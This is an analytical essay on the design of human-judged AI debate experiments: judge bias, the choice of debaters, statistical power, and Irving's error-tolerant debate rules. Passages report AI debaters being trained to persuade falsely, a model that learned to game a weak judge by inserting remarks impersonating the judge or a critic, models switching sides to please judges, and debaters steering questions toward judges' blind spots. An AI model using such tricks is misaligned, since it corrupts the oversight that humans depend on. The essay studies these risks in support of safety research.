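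### Judges of little-known science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that general beliefs would predict specific ones. They chose 10 scientific and technological developments that few laypeople follow closely, such as quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each development, they wrote one true and one false general statement and 10 pairs of specific claims, for 100 pairs in all.

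One subject was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable one should find it plausible that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The competing claim, which is true, is that the country banned such flights, restricting an existing market. Across the human experiments, judges' general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time before they saw any arguments, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

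The researchers kept responses from 507 people in five experiments. They aimed for equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and randomly discarded some responses from any group that was too large. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, argued both sides of each debate in three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge either saw one debate or questioned one consultant.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
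|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges with the right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate followed by a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

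The size of the debate effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate judges started 10 points below the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. Another 232 people in the study read debates and answered alone before discussing them with other people or AI systems. With them included, accuracy among all 324 debate readers rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points instead of 16. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups, 57.6% against 48.8%, could easily be due to chance. The formats also differed, because consultancy judges could ask questions while debate judges read a finished exchange.

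Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appeared to carry over to related claims. For example, a judge might read the debate about American policy and then answer a question about whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. But judges answered only 58.4% of these questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the study's many tests). Final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered about the debated claim, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −15 to +13 points, so the benefit may have carried over fully or hardly at all.

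The study's best human results came from weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). After the experiment, the researchers put judges who had read the same debate into 72 hypothetical groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of those who said they were more confident. An ordinary majority vote would have been right 62.5% of the time, so the weighting produced a net gain of only two correct groups. The make-up of a group mattered much more. Groups in which most members began with the right general belief were right 86% of the time after weighted voting, compared with 44% for groups in which most began with the wrong one. This is consistent with the jury theorem, under which pooling votes works poorly when most members lean towards the wrong answer.

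The average improvement also depends on whom the experimenters recruit. If 80% of the judges had held the right general belief, instead of about half, and each group had changed its answers at the same rate, accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. Recruiting equal numbers from each group makes comparisons between the groups more precise, but experimenters who want to predict results for a real workforce should weight each group by its share of that workforce.

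Carro and colleagues acknowledge the conflict that Irving and Askell identified, and they chose subjects on which people's prior beliefs would be weak. This makes the answer key easier to defend but the experiment a weak test of ethical bias, since few people's politics or morals depend on whether quantum computers work. The correct claims also always suited judges with the right general belief and never the other judges, whose lower scores may therefore reflect ignorance as much as bias.

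The answer key can be doubtful even when the subject is unfamiliar. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. One general statement they counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Laboratories have printed living tissue and some simple structures, but not a full-sized working heart or kidney ready for transplant. A well-informed judge might therefore reject the statement and be placed in the group with the wrong general belief.

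### What judges believe about the AI system

Judges also have beliefs about the AI they are supervising. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when people know an AI system's answer and have been told the system is usually right. If it is right 75% of the time, its answer is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25). A judge with no other information should move from 50% to 75% confidence in that answer. Some deference is reasonable, so experimenters have to look for bias in what judges do after that update.

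In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who talked to it without reading the arguments were right on 69%, significantly fewer than GPT-3.5 alone. Those who read the arguments were right on 73%, not significantly different from GPT-3.5 alone.

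The arguments seem to have made people less deferential. People who read them moved less towards the system's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The last result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, but the bonus depended on whether an AI system could learn from how they asked questions, not on their own answers.

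For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. Participants reported a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated the probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. As before, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

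The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = .19). In the first wave of 67 participants, the people with lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, who could earn $15 for every correct answer and were told more clearly that they could research for longer. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

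Online research made participants more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong, and the $15 bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any part of the reasoning. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between two Lojban translations and explained several words in each. Confirming the meaning of a word that appeared in both would not have helped a participant tell which translation was right.

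The sources might also have misled them. GPT-4 learned from a lot of online text, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which websites are often wrong or confusing. To distinguish this from confirmation bias, experimenters could ask other people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. If they made the same mistakes, the websites would be a likely cause.

The researchers also recruited 10 people who worked without AI, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Scores in the main experiment clustered much more tightly around the AI's own score of 75%, as expected if most people usually followed its answers. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the AI's answers may have held back some capable judges as well as helping weaker ones.

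Recchia and colleagues warn that if judges can guess the system's answer, their opinion of the system may influence them before a debate begins, an effect the researchers call "implicit consultancy". For example, people hired to check whether a powerful system is safe may already assume that it is. Experimenters should therefore ask judges how reliable they think the system is and which answer they think it favours. They could also randomly assign judges to two groups, telling one that the system is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and give each group questions for which its figure is true.

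Judges' trust in AI could also be mistaken for a political bias. Suppose supporters of harsh sentencing distrust AI companies more than opponents do. They might reject an AI's argument for shorter sentences because of its source, and experimenters who recorded only the judges' views on prison would attribute the rejection to those views. Comparing judges' responses to the same arguments attributed to an AI or to a person would help separate the two explanations.

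Judges' knowledge matters too. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at factual questions from that research and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). They suggest that people used their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise trusted the chatbot. Another possible explanation is that people talked for longer about harder questions. If the first explanation is right, judges will contribute less as AI systems come to know everything the judges know.

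### Are wrong answers sincere?

A judge can give a wrong answer without believing it. Someone who knows that unemployment fell under a president they dislike might say it rose, to criticise the president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this by paying some Americans for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. The payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for admitting they did not know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Many of the unpaid participants were apparently supporting their party or guessing in its favour.

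Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) similarly concluded in *You Cannot Be Serious* that many people treat questions about economic conditions as requests for an opinion unless something prompts them to do otherwise. In two nationally representative surveys, they offered some people money for accurate answers and showed others a message asking them to be accurate. Both methods reduced partisan differences in the answers.

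Payment might instead lead people to guess what is in the answer key. A vaccine sceptic who expects university researchers to rely on government figures can earn the money by giving the government's answer without believing it. The partisan gap would then shrink even if nobody's beliefs changed. This explanation works less well for the message that Prior and colleagues used, because nobody earned anything by matching the key. The message may still have prompted people to give the official answer, however.

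Experimenters can ask judges separately what they believe and what answer they expect to be in the researchers' key. If payment changes the answers only of judges who expect the key to differ from their own view, those judges are probably giving their guess about the key rather than what they believe. Assigning payment at random would show how much it affects answers on the particular subject. Payment does not always reduce bias, and it made no difference in the experiments on political syllogisms described earlier.

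A wrong verdict does as much damage to a reward model when the judge doesn't believe it as when they do, but the remedy is different. Judges who answer wrongly out of loyalty to a party may stop if developers pay for accuracy or just ask for it, while judges who believe a falsehood need evidence. An experiment that pays for correct answers will probably understate the problem of insincere verdicts if people who judge AI outputs at work receive a flat fee.

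### Replacing people with AI judges

Using AI systems to play biased people would be much cheaper. Rahman and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the assigned persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

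Rahman and colleagues saw the higher scores as a sign that such judges could help supervise AI, but they are a defect in a study of human bias, because a good stand-in should make the same mistakes as the person it represents. Personas also did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts after debates closer to those of the matching people. The two agreed 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. After consultancy, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

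In Carro and colleagues' study, people with wrong general beliefs were right 20% of the time before a debate and 44% after, but AI judges told to hold such beliefs did not always improve. Of the models tested this way, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model balanced these conflicting instructions.

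Personas also bring the researchers' own stereotypes into the experiment. Carro and colleagues used 20 characters to induce correct and false beliefs in smaller models. Those meant to hold correct beliefs included a physicist and an atheist biologist, and those meant to hold false ones included a conservative Christian and a peace activist. This may be good enough for producing mistakes about exoplanets, but in a study of ethical bias it would build in an assumption about which groups reason badly, which the experiment is supposed to test.

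AI judges are still useful for finding ambiguous questions or testing software before people take part. Newer models may imitate people better, but experimenters would have to compare them item by item with human verdicts on the same subject. Matching the average score would not be enough, because a model could make mistakes as often as people do but on different questions.

### What screening removes

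Experimenters have good reason to exclude people who click through without reading. But if they also exclude people who reason badly, they could screen out the bias they want to measure, because it may work through poor reasoning. Rahman and colleagues favoured thoughtful judges for their debates, so their results may be weak evidence about people who would dismiss an unwelcome argument in a sentence.

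Suppose that 70 of every 100 applicants have a slight bias, with a congruence gap of 4 points, and the other 30 have a strong one, with a gap of 40. A screening test rejects 10 applicants from the first group and 20 from the second. Suppose also that debate narrows the gap to 1 point in the first group but widens it to 52 in the second.

| Judges | Average gap without debate | Average gap after debate |
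|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 14.8 points | 16.3 points |
| The 70 who passed screening | 9.1 points | 8.3 points |

Debate increases the average bias among all applicants but reduces it among those who passed. An experimenter who tested only those who passed would miss the harm that Irving and Askell feared for judges below some threshold of ability.

Screening judges is appropriate if developers will screen their own judges the same way, because the experiment then tests the whole system, including how judges are selected. But a screening test on one subject may not work for another, since someone who is fair about vaccines may be unfair about prisons. The screening questions also need a reliable answer key. If the key contains one camp's mistakes, members of the other camp will be rejected for giving correct answers.

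Excluding judges after they have seen the arguments can also bias the comparison between methods. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who finished too quickly or failed an attention check that came after the arguments. If a debate is harder to follow than a conversation with one consultant, such a check may remove more of the inattentive judges from the debate group, which would make debate look better. Experimenters can avoid this by checking attention before they assign judges to a method. They can also let people who do badly on a reasoning test take part, record their scores, and report the results with and without those people.

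## Choosing debaters and reading the numbers

Even carefully chosen judges will look better than they are if the debaters trying to mislead them are bad at it. Training rewards AI debaters for winning, so judges will eventually face strong arguments for wrong answers, and an experiment should test how they handle them. The experiment also needs enough judgements to distinguish a real difference between the camps from chance.

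### Finding a good liar

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hypothesized that under optimal play, the argument a person finds most convincing will lead to a true and useful answer. They expected weak debaters to miss important arguments and so produce worse answers, but hoped that misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy if the two sides were about equally skilled.

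A debate between an honest expert and a clumsy liar doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the liar in a debate about prisons just repeats that long sentences must deter burglars, and judges who favour harsh sentences still pick the right answer 75% of the time. Now suppose a better liar cites a real study from the one state where reoffending fell and objects that the other side's figures stop too early, and the same judges pick the right answer 55% of the time.

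Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by hiring skilled debaters. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says they recruited half of New York University's debate team. He also describes experiments by Akbir Khan and others that varied the skill of AI debaters. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were better at winning. With a single consultant, accuracy fell as the consultant's skill rose, but the AI judge in that test believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In later work with a better-calibrated judge, accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill.

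Testing debaters at several skill levels gives some idea of what stronger debaters would do. In a study of ethical bias, experimenters should plot the results separately for congruent and incongruent items, because better debaters might make judges more accurate when the judges' camp likes the correct answer and less accurate when the camp dislikes it.

When a subject is morally charged, it is harder to find people who will argue well for an answer they think is false. Some people would refuse to argue that Yusuf's religion makes him probably guilty, and others would do it half-heartedly. If more people refuse one side than the other, the verdicts will partly depend on who was left to argue that side. Experimenters can ask volunteers in advance which positions they won't defend, and assign a question only to people willing to take either side. Such people may be unusual, but debaters don't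 have to represent the public, though judges might. Paying debaters for winning would give them a reason to try.

AI models may also refuse to argue their assigned side, or qualify their case until they have conceded it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* raises the concern that models trained to be truthful would use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared position, so it requires each debater to keep its arguments consistent with the general belief behind its assigned answer. Experimenters can check whether such a rule works by asking readers who don't know the key which answer each debater defended. They should also report how often the models refused each side.

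Instructions alone may not produce the most effective liar. Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetorical techniques to use and did not study whether models would discover them through training. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* argued for fixed statements, and the researchers acknowledge that their results cover average cases, not the worst claims an AI system might find to exploit a judge.

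### Models that argue against their own view

The group that ran that study had earlier tested whether AI models argue better for positions they hold, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They used questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

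The researchers put 300 questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models debated these in pairs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

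All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. The researchers measured this with Elo ratings, a system used in chess, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. They took the result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Some positions, however, are hard for anyone to defend. If all four models think the trainer should be honest, that side may win because it has the better arguments or because the judge agrees with it. When Haiku judged the same question repeatedly with different debaters, it chose the same answer about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior views played a substantial part. To separate these explanations, experimenters could find questions on which two models disagree and have both argue for the same answer against the same opponent. If the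 model that believed the answer won more often, after allowing for its general skill, the position itself could not explain the difference.

Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view, but their arguments against it were rated higher. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for its view and one against, without being told which was which. It judged the arguments against the debater's view to be better, particularly in clarity and relevance, and those arguments also tended to contain more evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt that the comparison with human psychology holds for AI. A debater with a weak position may also have to cite more evidence to make it plausible. Win rates are a better guide than these ratings for choosing debaters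 to test judges, because an argument can look good alone but fail when an opponent answers it.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like when told that the judge held views opposed to their own, but rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. Experimenters studying ethical bias should therefore assign the sides, because otherwise an answer that the judge dislikes may have no one to defend it.

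Carro and colleagues used questions with no answer key, so they could count how often each side won but could not measure the judge's accuracy. The study is still useful for choosing debaters.

### What to compare debate with

An accuracy of 70% after debate means little unless we know how accurate the same kind of judges would have been without the debate. Each comparison condition below removes something that debate provides.

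| Condition | What judges receive | What a comparison with debate measures |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the same amount of time | The whole benefit of debate over thinking alone |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who may be wrong | The benefit of adding an opponent |
| Opening statements only | One statement from each side, with no replies | The benefit of rebuttal |

The first comparison matters because beating a misleading consultant is easier than beating a judge's own knowledge. Michael mentions work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which debate gave no positive results on exam-style questions when a weaker AI model was the judge.

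*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes debates with only opening statements, again with AI judges. In several comparisons, the judges' error rate was only about one percentage point lower after a full debate than after opening statements alone. Rebuttals seem to have added little in those cases, though they might matter more when a debater can point out a human judge's bias.

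The consultancy comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the study of COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues, consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Combining the published results for each type of session shows that judges were right 83.9% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37.4% with an untruthful one. Debate judges were right 70.1% of the time. If q is the share of consultants who argue for the truth, consultancy matches debate when

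83.9q + 37.4(1 − q) = 70.1

which gives q = 0.70. If more than about 70% of consultants had been truthful, judges would have done better with a consultant than with a debate. This assumes that judges would have responded to each consultant in the same way, although they would probably trust advisers more if they knew them to be usually right. A 50% rate is reasonable for testing protection against an unreliable system, but it can't show which method works better with a mostly reliable one.

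### Speaking order and hidden answers

When debaters took turns in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker could answer the first immediately and had the last word. Liu and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, were more accurate when the truthful side spoke first. Experimenters can't assume that either position is always better, so each side should speak first in half the debates.

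Experimenters can easily reverse the order of the debaters if both write their statements for each round before seeing what the other has written in that round, because swapping the statements on the page doesn't make the replies incoherent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* did this, producing 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims. If debaters take turns, experimenters need to run a new debate with the order reversed.

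They also need to balance speaking order within each camp's congruent and incongruent items. Suppose the truthful side wins 65% of the time when it speaks second and 55% when it speaks first, whatever the judge's politics. If the answer that suits camp A always comes second, camp A will have a congruence gap of 10 points and camp B a gap of −10. Camp A will look biased toward its own side and camp B against its own, even though neither camp's leaning affected its verdicts.

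Whoever runs the sessions should not know the answers. Someone who does might nod at a good point or give a struggling judge more time. The risk is greater when judges confer. In the group discussions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, a neutral coordinator encouraged people to take part and closed the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator who knew the answer could, without meaning to, end the discussion as soon as the group reached it. Anyone who decides which sessions to exclude should not know the answers either. In an online study, the file names and the order of the answers should not reveal which one is correct.

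### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose an experimenter expects judges to be right 60% of the time without debate and 70% with it. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the experiment's power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, the number of judgements needed in each group is approximately

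n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84 comes from the 80% standard. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 judgements per group and 706 in all.

Finding out whether debate affects the camps differently takes many more judgements. There are now four groups, or cells, because each camp is measured with and without debate. The experimenter subtracts one camp's gain from the other's, so chance errors in all four accuracies affect the result. If those accuracies are between 60% and 70%, the terms in square brackets add up to about 0.90 instead of 0.45. Detecting that debate helps one camp 10 points more than the other then takes about 706 judgements in each cell, or about 2,820 in all. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many, or more than 11,000.

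*Humans Correct Their Judgments* planned for at least 200 people, with 20 in each of ten cells. Its calculation assumed a medium-sized effect (f = 0.25), which is a difference of about 24 percentage points between two equal groups with accuracies around 60% or 70%. The main debate condition ended up with 92 people and the consultancy condition with 80, which gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 points in final accuracy. It could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

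All these calculations treat each judgement as independent. Eight verdicts from one person tell an experimenter less than one verdict from each of eight people, because a gullible or well-informed person will tend to be so every time. If each judge works under only one condition, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With eight judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The simple comparison would then need about 1,200 judgements from 150 people, and the comparison between camps about 4,800 from 600.

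Having each judge work both with and without debate can reduce these numbers, since differences in general ability partly cancel out. This won't remove the problem if some people benefit from debate much more than others. Reusing the same questions also limits what an experimenter can learn. A thousand verdicts on four questions might give a precise result for those four, but they are weak evidence about others.

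### Did debate help one camp more?

Debate's advantage over consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' study was statistically significant for mainstream judges (15.2 points) but not for sceptics (4.7 points). It is tempting to conclude that debate helped the mainstream judges more, but that requires a test of the difference between the two gains:

(71.1 − 55.9) − (69.0 − 64.3) = 15.2 − 4.7 = 10.5 points

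The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary by chance. For a percentage P from n sessions, the squared standard error is P(100 − P)/n. Adding this up for the four cells gives:

| Judges and method | Correct | Sessions | Squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 71.1% | 232 | 8.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 55.9% | 227 | 10.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 69.0% | 216 | 9.9 |
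| Sceptical, consultancy | 64.3% | 221 | 10.4 |
| Total | | 896 | 40.0 |

The standard error is the square root of 40.0, or about 6.3 points. The difference of 10.5 points is 1.66 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 23 points, so debate might have helped mainstream judges far more than sceptics, or slightly less.

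This calculation does not account for each judge completing several sessions, on average 6.6 with a consultant and 8.8 with debaters. Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated judgements when they tested whether the effect of debate depended on the judge's camp, and they also found no significant difference (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13).

The standard error was 6.3 points, so the difference between the camps' gains had to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 10.5 points, the study would have needed about 640 independent judgements per cell, nearly three times as many as it had.

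The paper also gives p = 0.2 in the text but p < 0.01 in a caption for the sceptics' gain of 4.7 points. The standard error of that gain is about 4.5 points, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

### Interpreting patterns of results

The main comparison should be between camps as well as between methods. The table below lists results an experimenter might find after debate, assuming each difference is too large to be due to chance.

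| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps become more accurate | Debate helps judges with either leaning | Whether the congruence gap has also shrunk |
| Only one camp becomes more accurate | Debate may help that camp more | The difference between the camps' gains, and errors in the key that favour one camp |
| The camps' verdicts converge, but accuracy does not rise | Judges changed their minds without getting closer to the truth | Whether they followed the more skilful debater or one another |
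| Confidence rises, but accuracy does not | Judges found the arguments persuasive but not helpful | Whether confident verdicts are more often right |
| The camps move apart, and overall accuracy stays the same | Debate strengthened existing leanings | Each camp's accuracy on congruent and incongruent items |

The first result is the most encouraging, but it doesn't prove that debate has reduced bias. If each camp's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on congruent items and from 60% to 70% on incongruent ones, debate has given everyone useful information but left the congruence gap at 20 points.

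Overall accuracy can hide opposite changes among judges with different beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and gave it either right or wrong general beliefs. Its overall accuracy barely changed after debate, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong ones. Consultancy had the opposite effect, as accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the right beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% with the wrong ones. This brought the two groups of judges closer together, while overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48%. An experimenter who wanted only to reduce disagreement would have preferred consultancy, although it made judges with the right beliefs much less accurate.

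Judges can also converge because they copy one another. In the same study, groups of three AI judges discussed the debates they had read. When the researchers required them to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Experimenters who let judges confer should therefore record each person's verdict before and after the discussion.

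In that study, human judges became more confident after consultancy but no more accurate, while their confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Before training AI systems on confident verdicts alone, developers should check accuracy and confidence separately for each camp. If one camp tends to be more confident, keeping only confident verdicts will give its leaning more influence over the training.

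## What the results say about questions nobody can mark

Suppose an experiment finds that judges choose the right answer 80% of the time after debates on charged claims with a reliable answer key. Developers would like to use the same judges on questions without a key. Some of these have answers that nobody knows yet, such as whether an untried sentencing law will reduce reoffending. Others, such as whether the new sentences are just, may have no answer that anybody could check. Developers have to infer how well people judge either kind from how well they judge questions with a key.

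### From marked questions to unmarked ones

Applying the results to questions nobody can mark assumes that those questions have right answers, that judges get them wrong about as often as questions that can be marked, and that debaters find it no easier to mislead people about them. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer to a question like "Is this prison sentence just?" Questions about the effect of a sentencing law do have right answers, but judges may be less accurate on them than they were on the questions in the experiment.

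Experimenters can correct for differences they have measured. Suppose judges are right on 85% of mild questions and 70% of charged ones when there is an answer key, and 80% of the questions without a key are charged. The judges' expected accuracy on the questions without a key is then 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 70% = 73%. But charged questions often lack a key because the evidence is thin, and thin evidence leaves more room for bias. If judges are right on only 55% of the charged questions without a key, their accuracy falls to 61%, and the experimenters can't detect the difference.

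In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before trusting a system trained through debate. They suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to others. Where there is no answer key, they would check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, though these checks could miss biases nobody has thought of. They also restrict their hypothetical system to research on AI and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased in that field. Their case for debate therefore doesn't require people to be reliable judges of contested moral questions.

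Experimenters can use questions that can be marked as stand-ins for those that can't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests tasks that experts can mark and non-experts cannot, as well as finished research whose results the AI system has not seen. An experimenter studying ethical bias could adapt the second idea by holding debates about a sentencing law while its official evaluation is still under way. The judges would give their verdicts before the evaluation came out, and the experimenter would mark them afterwards. This is a stronger test than asking about a settled fact, because neither the judges nor the debaters could have picked up the answer beforehand. But it only covers questions that somebody knows how to evaluate, and judges may behave differently on questions that nobody knows how to evaluate.

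### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving proposed designing debate to tolerate some of people's mistakes, rather than trying to show that they judge every question well. His proposal starts from an imaginary procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask people for a verdict at the end of each branch. Nobody could run all of it, so a debate follows only one branch, and the debaters' skill is supposed to lead to the same conclusion. But if people are systematically wrong about some of the questions they are asked, even the full procedure could reach a false conclusion.

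Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The debate then has some extra rules:

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions for rejection. R(x) = 1 means that he rejects people's answer to question x.
2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions: Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, where x is drawn from a specified distribution of questions, μ (mu).
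3. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds despite Bob's replacements.

The questions that people actually get wrong are one of the sets Bob could mark. If Alice can win no matter which permitted set he chooses, her argument does not depend on people's mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 10. If Alice can prove her claim from any one of 12 answers, at least two will remain, so she will win. If she needs all 12 to be right, Bob can defeat her by changing one. The method therefore favours claims with many independent lines of support over claims that depend on a long chain of reasoning.

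Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and he was unsure how much of it would hold for real ones. A list of every question Bob rejects would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff says whether to reject it, and the system then resets him so that he can't adjust his answers during the debate. The developer can check that Cliff stays within the limit by testing him on a sample of questions. However, Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

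### How a 1% error rate can become 50%

The limit on Bob means little until someone specifies which questions the 1% refers to. It could be 1% of the questions people ordinarily face, or 1% of the questions trained debaters put to them. Irving warned that the two could be very different.

If people err on 1% of ordinary questions but debaters steer half of their queries into that 1%, half of the answers used in debates will be wrong. More generally, if debaters ask no question more than k times as often as it ordinarily comes up, then

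error rate in debates ≤ k × ordinary error rate

In this example, k is 50. A survey showing that people are right 99% of the time could be accurate and still give developers false confidence.

Bob's extra power doesn't solve the problem if developers use one set of questions to estimate people's errors and another to limit Bob. Suppose people get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but half of the questions used in debates. If developers estimate ε as 1% from the ordinary questions and let Bob change 1% of the answers used in debates, he can correct only one in fifty of the wrong ones. If the limit is also measured on ordinary questions, Bob can mark all the questions people get wrong, but he can change half of the answers used in debates, and Alice may seldom be able to prove anything.

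In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge. When no opponent was present, the model learned to exploit a weakness in the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. An audit of the judge on ordinary solutions would probably have included few of them. People may not fall for this trick, but training will also reward debaters for finding tricks that do work on people.

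Ethical biases probably cluster in a way that debaters could exploit. Thaler's experiment showed that people tend to trust political messages that suit their party, so a debater who knows the topic and the judge's politics can make a good guess at the judge's bias. But the bias was modest, and a modest bias changes a majority verdict only when the question is already close. If it lowers the share of judges who are right by 9 points, a correct majority of 55% becomes a minority of 46%, while a correct majority of 80% falls only to 71%. A dishonest debater would therefore gain most from close questions on charged subjects. These might be rare in ordinary conversation, but a debater could bring them up repeatedly.

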